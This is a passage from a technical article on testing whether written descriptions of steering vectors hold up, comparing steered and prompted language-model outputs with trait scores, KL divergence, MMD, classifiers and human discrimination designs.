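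The experimenters concluded that the vector can't stand for evil alone, and their measurements support this. They also argued that it is better understood as a dread vector that leads to evil when nothing prevents it, but the evidence for this is weaker. A prompt for "evil but not dreadful" answers gave a slightly lower projection than the prompt for dreadful ones, which they call mild evidence. Their results held across random seeds and steering strengths, but mainly for this one small model.

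### Why the dread prompt was not a plain round trip

The model's description was mostly about dread. A plain round trip would have turned only that description into a prompt, but the experimenters added "but not evil", and the low evil score is partly the result of that request. The experiment shows that a text can score high on projection without being evil, but not what a prompt for dread would have done by itself.

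If a prompt for dread alone produced answers with an evil score near 93, the description would pass the test on this trait, because the word "dread" would be enough to make Qwen's answers evil. If the score stayed near 19, the description would have left out the vector's most obvious effect. The published numbers are compatible with either outcome.

Qwen was also describing a neologism that the experimenters had trained on steered answers, not the vector itself, so an error could have come from the training as easily as from the description. The neologism had a lower evil score than the vector, 80.21 against 92.89, so it did not copy the vector's effect exactly. To test whether its unusual behavior came from training on the steered model's text, the experimenters built a second steering vector from the same answers. This vector produced about as much evil as the original and made the text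 less coherent, but it did not raise the projections the way the neologism did.

### Sycophancy, hallucination and the choice of names

The experimenters repeated the procedure with a vector for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Qwen's description of the resulting neologism was mostly about warmth. Answers prompted to be "warm but not sycophantic" again had high projections, but they scored 55.37 for sycophancy, compared with 89.13 for steered answers. This 34-point drop is less than half the drop for evil, so warmth and sycophancy were harder to separate.

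The description for hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as facts, was mostly about mysticism. A mystical prompt also gave high projections, but this time the trait score didn't fall much. The mystical answers tended to correct the user and then play along with the falsehood, for instance by saying that President Kennedy never met aliens and then imagining the meeting. The judge counted this as hallucination, but another judge might not. So the two scores may agree because the trait was loosely defined.

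Some of these mismatches may be due to poorly chosen trait names. When a model plays an evil character, it tends to write like a theatrical villain, full of gloom and menace, while people who do real harm mostly talk like everyone else. If the answers that Qwen wrote to build the vector were melodramatic, "dread" describes them well and "evil" was a poor label. Likewise, much of what researchers call sycophancy in models is an eagerness to please, which is close to warmth. Qwen's synonyms for the sycophancy neologism included "crush", "smitten" and "head-over-heels", which suggest infatuation. That fits a model desperate for the user's approval better than one that flatters for gain. If so, the descriptions were more accurate than the labels, but would have scored poorly on a test for only the labeled trait.

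A more skeptical reading is that it is hard to train neologisms that yield faithful descriptions. Gemma, for example, gave "solitary" and "lone" for a word that meant frequent use of "like". Dread might then be a by-product of the training. The high projections of the dreadful answers count against this, since those answers came from an ordinary prompt with no neologism. But a projection reduces thousands of numbers to one, and the dreadful answers may differ from the steered ones in many directions that it doesn't measure.

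### Other differences that one score can miss

Scoring all three sets of answers for dread would have helped settle the question about Qwen. If the steered answers scored high on both evil and dread, a description that mentioned only one would be incomplete, however closely it matched the steered answers on that trait. The experimenter can choose traits to score from the description, the original label and the steered outputs, and add general ones such as length and coherence.

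Answers that match on the named trait may also differ in how relevant they are to the user's question. Hewitt and colleagues also trained neologisms for five topics from the AxBench benchmark and had a judge score the answers from 0 to 2 on topic, fluency and how well they followed the user's request. The neologisms for islands and for payments both scored 2.00 on topic, so comparing topic scores alone would show no difference between them. But the answers about islands scored 1.89 for following the request, while those about payments scored 1.56.

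AxBench combines the three scores into a harmonic mean, which is 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c) for scores a, b and c. A low score on any of them pulls the mean down, but the mean doesn't show which one was low. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 whether the 1 is for the topic or for following the request. The prompted and steered answers in a round-trip test could therefore get the same combined score for opposite reasons, so the three scores need to be compared separately.

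The average also doesn't show how a trait is spread over the answers. A vector can average 50 out of 100 by making half the answers completely formal and leaving the other half completely casual, while a prompt can get the same average by making every answer slightly formal. A plot of the individual scores would show the difference.

A vector may even produce different traits at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a model toward four tasks, one at each of four strengths. One task was to write with negative sentiment, so "writes negatively" would be a good description of the direction at one strength and a bad one at the other three. An experimenter who scored only sentiment, at the wrong strength, might conclude that the vector did nothing. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that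 each steered toward a different task, but whose sum steered toward an unrelated third task. Correct descriptions of two vectors can therefore fail to describe their sum. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the experiments show that such vectors exist in ordinary language models, but not how common they are among vectors that people build for other purposes.

The more traits an experimenter compares, the more will differ by chance. If they compare 20 traits and count a difference as real when chance would produce it only 5 percent of the time, they should expect about one false alarm even if the prompted and steered outputs are equivalent. Repeating the comparison on new questions, only for the traits that differed, removes most false alarms but doesn't reveal differences in traits the experimenter left off the list.

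## Comparing the output distributions

Two sets of answers can agree on several trait scores and still be very different. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that generate text by gradually removing noise, proves this for two common scores, which measure how predictable the texts are to another language model and how varied the words are within each text. For any collection of texts of equal length, some mixture of at most three of them exactly matches the collection's average on both scores. A model that could write only three answers could therefore pass a test on these two averages.

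The strictest criterion for a round-trip test rules this out. Write P for the probabilities of the steered model and Q for those of the unsteered model with the plug-in instruction. The criterion is that for every question x and every possible answer y,

Q(y | x) = P(y | x)

If P and Q were equal, the prompted and steered outputs would have the same average and spread on every trait, including traits that nobody thought to score. An instruction is very unlikely to make P and Q exactly equal, so the practical question is how far apart they are.

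### KL divergence

The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single question it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The logarithm expresses how many times more probable an answer is with the vector than with the instruction, and the KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the answers that the steered model writes. It is zero if P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a factor of ten corresponds to 2.3 nats.

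Suppose a user asks whether to repaint a kitchen, and the first token of the answer can be only one of three. The vector makes the model evasive, so it sometimes answers with a question that begins with "Why".

| First token | Steered | Prompted | Share of KL(steered ‖ prompted) | Share of KL(prompted ‖ steered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Perhaps" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes" | 0.20 | 0.29 | −0.074 | 0.108 |
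| "Why" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.230 | −0.023 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.156 | 0.085 |

The entry for "Why" in the fourth column, for example, is 0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.01) = 0.230. Greedy decoding would show no difference here, because "Perhaps" is the most probable token in both cases.

The two totals differ because each direction averages over a different model's answers. KL(steered ‖ prompted) is large when the instruction leaves out something the steered model does, such as asking a question back. KL(prompted ‖ steered) is large when the instruction adds something the steered model rarely does. Suppose half the prompted answers are exactly like steered ones, and the other half complain about the model's own kitchen, which no steered answer does. Every steered answer is then half as probable under the instruction, so KL(steered ‖ prompted) is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats for the whole answer. KL(prompted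 ‖ steered) is infinite, because the steered model gives the complaints zero probability. An experimenter who computed only KL(steered ‖ prompted) would miss how much the instruction had added.

### From tokens to whole answers

The probability of an answer is a product with one factor per token, so its logarithm is a sum, and the KL divergence of whole answers is a sum over token positions t:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ E[ KL( P(next token | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(next token | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

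The E is the average over the beginnings y₁ … yₜ₋₁ that the steered model writes. Small differences per token add up over an answer. At 0.02 nats per token, an eighth of the difference in the kitchen example, an answer of 300 tokens accumulates 6 nats. A typical steered answer is then about 400 times (e⁶) more probable with the vector than with the instruction, although hardly any single token shows the difference. A figure in nats is hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports whether it is per token or per answer and how long the answers are.

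Steering research already uses KL divergence, but mostly to measure how far a vector moves the model from its baseline. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) built a vector that shortens a model's written reasoning. They set its strength using a bound meant to keep the KL divergence between unsteered and steered next-token probabilities below 0.001 nats. The vector still cut the length of the reasoning by up to 67 percent. They estimated the bound's constants from only 50 examples, so the divergence may have been larger at other tokens. Even so, a small KL divergence per token doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior.

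*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares interventions of equal size, measured by average KL divergence on neutral sentences, and warns that interventions matched this way may not disrupt a specific task equally. In a round trip, two interventions can also be equally far from the baseline without resembling each other. For example, a vector that makes answers gloomy and an instruction that makes them cheerful could both be 0.1 nats from the baseline. The test therefore has to compare the steered and prompted models directly.

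### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so the experimenter estimates the KL divergence from samples:

1. Sample an answer from the steered model at temperature 1, the setting that draws each token with the model's own probability, and record the probability of every token.
2. Give the unsteered model the plug-in instruction, the question and this same answer, as if it had already written the answer. Record the probability it assigns to every token. It generates nothing in this step.
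3. For each token, take the logarithm of the steered probability divided by the prompted one, and add these up over the answer.
4. Repeat this for many answers and questions, and average the sums.

Anyone who can add a vector to a model's activations can also read its token probabilities, so the procedure needs no extra access. To run the comparison in the other direction, the experimenter samples answers from the prompted model and computes their probabilities with the vector added.

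The estimate is right on average but noisy. In the kitchen example, the logarithm is 0 for "Perhaps", −0.37 for "Yes" and 2.30 for "Why". Ten sampled tokens won't include "Why" about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the estimate will then be zero or negative, even though the true value is 0.156.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) presents a way to reduce this noise. At each position of the sampled answer, it computes the KL divergence exactly from the probabilities of all possible next tokens. In the kitchen example, this gives 0.156 every time. For longer answers, some randomness remains, because the later positions depend on which answer the model wrote. The estimate can't be negative, and it takes little extra computation, because a model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary anyway.

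One test compared a small model that writes movie reviews with a version fine-tuned to write positive ones. The ordinary and improved estimates both averaged 6.76 nats per review, but with one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the ordinary estimate and 0.11 for the improved one. An experimenter using the ordinary estimate would need about twice as many samples to get the same reduction.

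A third formula, popular in reinforcement learning, did much worse, with an average of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54. It adds Q(y)/P(y) − 1 to the logarithm for each answer, so no term is negative. But when the fine-tuned model happened to write a negative review that was likely under the original model, this ratio became enormous. The same would happen in a round trip whenever the steered model wrote an answer that is rare for it but common for the prompted model.

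### Garbled tokens and shared text

Tokens that are rare under the prompt can account for most of the KL divergence if steering makes them more common. Suppose that strong steering makes the model insert a stray symbol at 1 percent of positions, and that the prompted model gives such symbols a probability of one in a million. The symbols contribute 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001), or about 0.092 nats per token. If a difference in tone contributes another 0.02, a perfect description of the tone would reduce the divergence only from 0.112 to 0.092. The symbols are a real difference between the outputs, but they don't show whether the prompt describes the tone correctly. The experimenter should check which tokens contributed most before concluding that a description is bad.

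The procedure also scores both models on the same text rather than letting each write its own. If a steered answer opens with a gloomy sentence, the unsteered model will tend to continue gloomily, with or without a good instruction, so the two models' predictions may barely differ on later tokens. If the prompted model had written its own answer, it might never have produced that first sentence, and the whole answer would have been more cheerful.

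The sum of the divergence over tokens correctly accounts for an unlikely opening, because those tokens contribute a large amount. Dividing the sum by the answer's length hides their contribution. An answer with 5 nats in its first ten tokens and none in the other 290 averages 0.017 nats per token, and an answer with a small difference at every token can have the same average. A plot of the divergence at each position distinguishes the two.

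The effect of an instruction probably also varies within an answer. Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same answers through a model with and without an instruction to be sycophantic and compared the activations. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others.

### Comparing samples with maximum mean discrepancy

KL divergence requires token probabilities, which are missing when the experimenter has only saved texts. In that case, they can compare the texts themselves using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two texts are. With s and s′ for two steered answers to a question and r and r′ for two prompted answers to it, the squared MMD is

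MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(r, r′) − 2 × average k(s, r)

If the steered and prompted answers come from the same distribution, a steered and a prompted answer are on average as similar as two answers from the same set, and MMD² is zero. If the average similarity is 0.30 between two steered answers, 0.26 between two prompted answers, and 0.22 between a steered and a prompted answer, then MMD² = 0.30 + 0.26 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.12.

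Some difference would appear by chance even if the distributions were equal. A permutation test shows how much. The experimenter pools the answers to each question, shuffles the labels "steered" and "prompted", and recomputes MMD² with the shuffled labels. They repeat this B times and count how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. *Open CDLM* gives the p-value as

p = (1 + number of shuffled values at least as large) / (B + 1)

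With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.001.

The choice of kernel determines which differences count. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared several kernels for language models in *Model Equality Testing*. One treats two texts as similar only if they are identical. With enough samples it will reveal any difference, but a small sample of long answers may contain no two identical texts. The kernel that worked best for them counts the positions at which two texts have the same token.

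This position-by-position kernel depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. For example, a steered model might answer "Yes, sir" half the time and "No, madam" the other half, while a prompted model answers "Yes, madam" and "No, sir" equally often. The two never give the same answer, but MMD² is zero because each word is equally common at its position in both models' answers. Conversely, an extra word at the start of every prompted answer shifts all the later words by one position, so the texts score as very different even if the rest is the same.

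MMD and KL divergence also treat rare events very differently. Suppose the steered model refuses to answer 1 percent of the time and otherwise writes what the prompted model writes. MMD² is then 0.01² times the MMD² between refusals and ordinary answers. *Open CDLM* shows that this is at most 0.0002 for a common type of kernel. If the prompted model never refuses, KL(steered ‖ prompted) is infinite. Rare but important events such as refusals could therefore have almost no effect on MMD while dominating KL divergence, so the experimenter should count them separately.

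### Auditing models with MMD

Gao and colleagues developed their test to check whether companies that sell access to a model serve the version they advertise. In simulations, models continued short passages from Wikipedia in five languages for up to 50 tokens. Each test used 25 passages, with about 10 continuations per passage from each of two versions of a model. At a significance level of 5 percent, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent for detecting compressed or watermarked versions, where power is the share of repeated trials in which the test finds the difference. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published.

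The test's power varied greatly between models. The test detected 8-bit compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely, in every trial with Llama-3 70B but in only 8 percent of trials with Llama-3.1 8B. When Gao and colleagues compared uncompressed models with themselves, the test wrongly reported a difference in 4 to 7 percent of trials, so 8 percent is barely above the false positive rate. The distributions may therefore still differ even if a round-trip test with ten answers per question finds no significant difference.

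A significant difference doesn't show that the description was wrong. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to five small models, comparing each model's outputs with and without a system message while leaving its weights unchanged. A system message containing only a space was enough for the test to report a different model in three of the five cases, and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens was enough in four. Putting the description in the system message may therefore change the outputs for reasons unrelated to its meaning. To measure this effect, an experimenter can add a condition with an instruction that has little content, such as "You are a helpful assistant."

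Wang and colleagues' own method compares models' choices instead of their text. Each model gets a task and several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and the method compares how often the models pick each tool. Using 20 tasks with 50 samples each, it distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. In the experiments with added system messages, it gave one false alarm in 15, compared with 10 in 15 for the text test.

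A round trip could also use categories. For the evasive vector, a judge could sort the answers into "answers directly", "changes the subject" and "asks a question back", and the experimenter could compare the frequencies. Differences in wording would then matter only if they changed the category. Wang and colleagues' statistic is a sum with one term per task, so it also shows which tasks contributed most to a difference. An experimenter can break down a round trip by question in the same way.

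### Which of two prompts is closer

When every instruction differs significantly from the vector, it is more useful to ask which of two instructions comes closer. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity for Model Selection in Generative Models*, designed a test for this kind of question, using models that generate images. Applied to a round trip, it has three sets of answers: steered answers S, and answers A and B from two prompts. The null hypothesis is that A is at least as close to S as B is. The test statistic is

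MMD²(S, A) − MMD²(S, B)

If this is positive by more than chance would explain, B is closer to S. The test assumes that A and B both differ from S, so it suits prompts that imitate a vector imperfectly.

Both distances use the same steered answers, so their errors are correlated. An unusual batch of steered answers tends to raise or lower both distances together, and much of the error cancels in the difference:

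variance of the difference = variance of A's distance + variance of B's distance − 2 × covariance

Suppose prompt A is "Answer gloomily" and prompt B is "Answer gloomily and evasively." Their squared distances from the steered answers are 0.031 and 0.024, each with a standard error of 0.004, and the errors are correlated at 0.75. The difference of 0.007 has a standard error of about 0.0028, and the p-value is about 0.007. An experimenter who treated the distances as independent would get a standard error of 0.0057 and a p-value of about 0.11, and might wrongly drop "evasively" from the description. Bounliphone and colleagues found in simulations that reusing the reference sample gave a more powerful test than splitting it in two.

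One of the two candidates can also be the unprompted baseline. If prompted answers are no closer to the steered answers than unprompted ones are, the instruction has produced no improvement that the kernel can measure. Even a prompt that wins the comparison may produce answers that are far from the steered ones.

The winner can also depend on the kernel. In *Anchor-based Maximum Discrepancy for Relative Similarity Testing*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out that A can be closer under one kernel and B under another, even when both kernels are of the same type. For instance, a prompt that copies a favorite phrase of the steered model may win under a kernel that compares tokens, while a prompt that matches the model's mood wins under one that compares meaning. Someone who wants a particular candidate to win can therefore look for a kernel that favors it. Zhou and colleagues propose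 first searching for the kernel that separates the two distances most, in either direction, then testing which candidate is closer. A simpler precaution is to fix the kernel before generating any prompted answers.

### The noise floor

Like trait scores, KL divergence and MMD need a noise floor. To measure it, the experimenter generates a second set of steered answers to the same questions, changing only the random seeds, and compares it with the first set. Repeating this shows how much the value varies. The prompted answers need the same check because they may vary more than the steered ones.

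The noise floor has to be measured with the same sample size as the main comparison. Suppose the experimenter records 50 first tokens for each condition in the kitchen example and adds up the squared differences between the observed frequencies. With unlimited data, the steered and prompted conditions would differ by 0.09² + 0.09², or 0.016. But two sets of 50 steered tokens differ by 0.018 on average by chance alone, and a steered and a prompted set differ by about 0.034. Without the noise floor, the experimenter would think the difference was about twice as large as it is. With 1,000 tokens per set, the noise floor falls to about 0.001.

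The MMD² formula above avoids this upward bias if the averages within each set leave out comparisons of an answer with itself. Its noise floor is then zero on average, and individual estimates can be negative. *Open CDLM* keeps the negative values, since replacing them with zero would bring back the bias. The steered-against-prompted value can also fall below a single measurement of the noise floor by chance, which is a reason to measure the floor more than once.

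KL divergence computed from probabilities has no sampling noise to subtract. If the same steered model scores its own answer twice, the two probabilities are equal and the result is zero, apart from small numerical differences between runs. The average still needs a standard error because it depends on which questions and answers went into it.

Few instructions will get down to the noise floor, so other comparisons help to judge the size of what remains. These values of MMD² are invented:

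| Comparison | MMD² |
|---|---|
| Steered answers and a second sample of steered answers | 0.001 |
| Answers to the plug-in instruction and to a paraphrase of it | 0.009 |
| Steered and prompted answers | 0.024 |
| Steered and baseline answers | 0.110 |

The value of 0.024 is far above the noise floor, so the residual difference is real. It is also much smaller than the difference of 0.110 between steered and baseline answers, so the instruction reproduced a good part of the vector's effect. Rewording the instruction alone produces a difference of 0.009, but squared distances in different directions don't simply add up, so the experimenter can't subtract 0.009 from 0.024 and attribute the rest to the description. A known-instruction control would show how large the difference is when the description is right.

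### What the number leaves out

A divergence measures how much two distributions differ, but not in what way. Suppose one instruction makes the model start every answer with "Certainly", and another makes it give dangerous advice in a few answers. Both prompted models could have a divergence of 5 nats from the steered model, and no calculation on the probabilities alone would show which difference matters more.

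To check how well MMD tracks a difference that people care about, Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between versions of a model with the difference in how many programming problems each version solved. The correlation was moderate (R² = 0.39). Some pairs had a large MMD but almost the same accuracy, often because both versions failed nearly every problem in different ways. For example, one version wrote incorrect code while the other produced nonsense.

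Finding out what a difference consists of requires describing it in words and testing the description. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated both steps in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their system shows a language model about 20 pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from the altered one, and asks it to state how they differ. A second language model uses the statement to score new answers by which of the two models they seem to come from, without being told the source. The system keeps a statement only if these scores separate the two models by more than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of statements tested.

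As a check, Pope and colleagues used instructions to give a model 36 different personas, so they knew the right answer in advance. The system found the persona in every run, and on average 65 percent of the topics they tested led to a statement that named it. Using statements that named the persona, the scorer ranked an answer from the altered model above one from the original 96 percent of the time. The figure was still 90 percent for statements that missed the persona, usually because they named a related but less specific trait.

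## Telling steered from prompted text with classifiers and human judges

"Classifier agreement" can refer to two tests of whether prompted answers match steered ones. In one, a classifier that recognizes a trait, such as formality, labels both sets of answers, and the experimenter counts how often the labels agree. In the other, the experimenter trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the two sets apart, and concludes that they match if it fails.

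The two tests can give opposite results. If all the answers are formal but the steered ones are always shorter than the prompted ones, the formality labels agree every time, but a discriminator can separate the answers perfectly by length.

### Agreement between trait labels

Some labels agree by chance. Suppose a classifier labels 90 percent of the steered answers and 90 percent of the prompted answers formal. Even if the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, of the questions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

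κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the labels agree on 91 percent of the questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Even a perfect description may not bring κ close to 1, because the answers are sampled. If the steered model has a 90 percent chance of answering each question formally, two sets of its answers will have a κ near 0. The experimenter should therefore first compute κ between two sets of steered answers. A κ of 0.5 between steered and prompted answers is excellent if the two steered sets reach 0.52, but poor if they reach 0.9.

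Researchers also use κ to check automatic judges against people. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), three reviewers compared each of 320 steered outputs with its unsteered baseline, and κ between the automatic judge and the reviewers' majority was 0.62. *Where Steering Signals Come From* reports agreement without correcting for chance. Its judge agreed with independent labels on 87.0 percent of 400 outputs, which would give a κ of 0.74 if the judge had labeled half of them positive.

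Trait labels can miss large differences. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) used prompts and vectors to make a Llama model express emotions, and had GPT-4o label the emotion in each answer. A simple prompt and a difference-of-means vector both produced the intended emotion 74.6 percent of the time. But on a scale of 1 to 5, the prompted answers scored 4.6 for coherence and the steered ones 3.8. Equal rates also don't show that the two methods succeeded on the same questions. If no question failed under both methods, the labels would agree on only 49.2 percent of questions.

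A classifier can also miss traits that readers notice. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), 190 people rated steered text on a separate scale for each of six emotions. Readers found text steered toward fear sadder as well, but the emotion classifier's scores for emotions other than the target mostly stayed level or fell. This may be partly because the classifier's probabilities for the emotions must add up to 1, so a fear score near 1 leaves almost nothing for sadness. A round trip using this classifier could therefore accept "fearful" as a complete description of the vector.

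The classifier also detected anger poorly. As the steering strength increased, its anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to slightly above 0.5. Readers did see the anger, and their average rating for it rose from 0.91 to 3.10 out of 7.

For most emotions, the classifier's scores correlated strongly with people's ratings (0.973 for fear). But each correlation was computed from averages at eight steering strengths, and both the average score and the average rating rose with strength. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the classifier labels individual answers correctly.

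### Training a discriminator

The experimenter collects steered and prompted answers to the same questions, labels each with its source, and trains a classifier on part of the data. The experimenter then tests it on answers to questions that were not in the training data. Otherwise the classifier might succeed by memorizing details, such as a brand of paint that the steered model always recommends for kitchens. With equal numbers of steered and prompted answers, guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

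The highest accuracy that any discriminator can reach depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P and Q are again the probabilities of an answer y under steering and under the instruction. TV is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no answers in common. The best strategy is to guess "steered" whenever P(y) is larger than Q(y), and "prompted" otherwise. Half the answers come from each source, so the probability that answer y appears and the guess is right is half the larger of P(y) and Q(y). The larger of two numbers is their average plus half their difference, so adding up over all answers gives

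best accuracy = ½ + TV/2

For the first token in the kitchen example, TV is (0 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.09, so even the best possible classifier would be right only 54.5 percent of the time. With 100 test answers, the standard error of the accuracy is 5 points, so this result would be hard to distinguish from guessing. With 2,500 answers, the standard error is 1 point, and the difference from guessing would be clear.

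A discriminator's true accuracy also gives a lower bound on TV. If it is 70 percent, TV is at least 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40. An accuracy near 50 percent proves much less, because a better classifier might be able to tell the texts apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers to identify which of four models had written a text, using models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. An older classifier, BERT, was right 66.0 percent of the time, and a newer one, LLM2vec, was right 87.3 percent of the time.

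In the same study, the discriminator's accuracy leveled off at about 10,000 training texts per model, far more than most steering experiments generate. A discriminator that fails after training on 200 answers may have had too few examples.

Differences that are hard to see in one answer can become obvious over many. *Forty Questions* (2026) identified models from one-word answers by combining evidence from many questions. With 31 questions asked four times each, it picked the right one of 94 models in 91 to 94 percent of trials, even though the models had a system message that was absent when the researchers built the reference profiles. A round-trip discriminator could likewise receive 20 answers at a time, all from the same source. Its accuracy would then be higher than for single answers and would need to be reported separately.

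### What gives the source away

Classifiers are very good at telling language models apart. Sun and colleagues' best classifier identified which of five chat models had written an answer 97.1 percent of the time. To find out which cues it relied on, they altered the texts and trained new classifiers on the altered versions:

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four open models (chance 25%) |
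|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Formatting only (headings, lists, bold) | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Summarized by another model | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |

Word choice carried most of the information. The first token alone gave about 50 percent accuracy, because the models open their answers differently. ChatGPT often began with "Certainly", while Claude tended to open with phrases such as "According to the text". Asking the open models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3 to 93.0 percent, so length was far from the only cue.

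Steered and prompted answers come from a single model, which should make them harder to separate than answers from different companies' models. When Sun and colleagues compared pairs of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, accuracy was between 63.1 and 85.5 percent. For answers from the same model with different sampling methods, it was at most 59.6 percent. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier identified which of three model sizes, all trained on the same data, had produced a text 55.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. None of these experiments compared steering with prompting, so they give only a rough scale for judging a round trip.

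A discriminator can succeed because of a difference that has little to do with the description. If every prompted answer begins with "Certainly" and no steered answer does, the discriminator can be right every time, even if the rest of the text is equivalent. Length can also give the answers away. Suppose steered answers average 200 words and prompted answers 240, and both lengths are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40. A discriminator that uses only length will be right about 69 percent of the time.

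The experimenter can test for such cues by removing them, as Sun and colleagues did. For example, the experimenter might delete the first sentence of every answer, strip the formatting or cut all answers to the same length, then retrain the discriminator. If deleting the first sentence lowers accuracy from 95 to 54 percent, most of the difference was in that sentence. If accuracy stays at 95 percent, the difference appears throughout the text, and the experimenter can have a language model describe it, as Pope and colleagues did.

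Software and hardware can also leave traces in a model's responses. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to infer from the responses which program and type of graphics processor had run the model. In a round trip, an experimenter might use the code that adds vectors to activations only for the steered answers, because it is often slower than standard software. A classifier could then tell the two sets of answers apart by their software, which is another reason to generate them all with the same software.

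As a control, a discriminator also needs to be trained to tell apart two separate samples of steered answers. It should score about 50 percent on new questions. A clearly higher score means that the samples differ in something other than the intervention, such as the limit on answer length.

### Designs for human readers

People can also try to tell steered text from prompted text, and a few experimental designs from perception research suit the task. In a two-alternative choice, a reader sees a steered and a prompted answer to the same question and says which is steered. The reader must first study some labeled examples, because most people don't know what steered text is like.

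Two other designs don't require readers to know this. In an ABX test, readers see a steered answer A, a prompted answer B and a third answer X, and decide whether X comes from the same source as A or B. X has to be a new answer, since anyone could match an exact copy. In a triangle test, readers see three answers, two of them from the same source, and pick the odd one out. Two steered answers to the same question also differ by chance, so a reader may pick an answer because it is the only one that mentions primer.

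The percentage of correct choices depends on the design, so researchers convert it into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). The idea is that each text leaves the reader with an impression that varies along a scale, such as how evasive it seems. The impressions from each source follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves. In a two-alternative choice, the reader picks the text that seems more evasive. The difference between two impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so

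share correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A d′ of 1 gives Φ(0.71), or 76 percent. In the length example, the averages are one standard deviation apart, so d′ is also 1. The accuracy there was 69 percent because the discriminator saw one answer at a time and had nothing to compare it with.

| Design | Correct by guessing | Correct if d′ = 1 |
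|---|---|---|
| Two-alternative choice | 50% | 76% |
| ABX | 50% | about 60% |
| Triangle | 33% | about 42% |

A result of 60 percent therefore indicates a much larger difference in an ABX test than in a two-alternative choice.

### Sixty correct out of a hundred

Suppose readers make 100 two-alternative choices and get 60 right. If they were only guessing, they would get 60 or more right about 2.8 percent of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that they can detect a difference. The estimate of d′ is √2 × 0.253, or 0.36, but it is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of correct choices runs from about 50 to 70 percent, which corresponds to a d′ between 0 and 0.74.

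The 60 percent could come from a slight difference in every pair or an obvious one in a few. If a fifth of the pairs contain a giveaway and readers guess on the rest, they will get 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 percent right. The score would be the same if a fifth of the readers knew what to look for and the rest guessed. The experimenter should check the results by pair and by reader. The calculation also assumes independent choices, which is doubtful if one person made all 100.

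Fifty-five correct choices would not be significant, since guessing does at least that well 18 percent of the time. But the confidence interval would run from about 45 to 65 percent, so readers might still be able to tell the answers apart fairly often. To argue that steered and prompted answers are practically the same, the experimenter has to set a limit in advance, such as 55 percent correct, and show that the true share is below it. If readers are guessing, about 620 choices give an 80 percent chance of showing that.

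### What human studies have compared

No one seems to have published a study in which people try to tell steered answers from prompted ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues come close. Their human raters compared answers from different methods, including prompts and vectors, but judged how expressive and fluent the answers were and did not try to identify which method produced each one.

The reviewers in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* saw a steered output and its baseline in random order, without knowing which was which. They picked the output that showed more of a named quality or of its opposite, or declared a tie. Replacing the baseline with a prompted answer would test whether the vector and the instruction produce the same amount of that quality. Readers might still be able to tell the two outputs apart in other ways.

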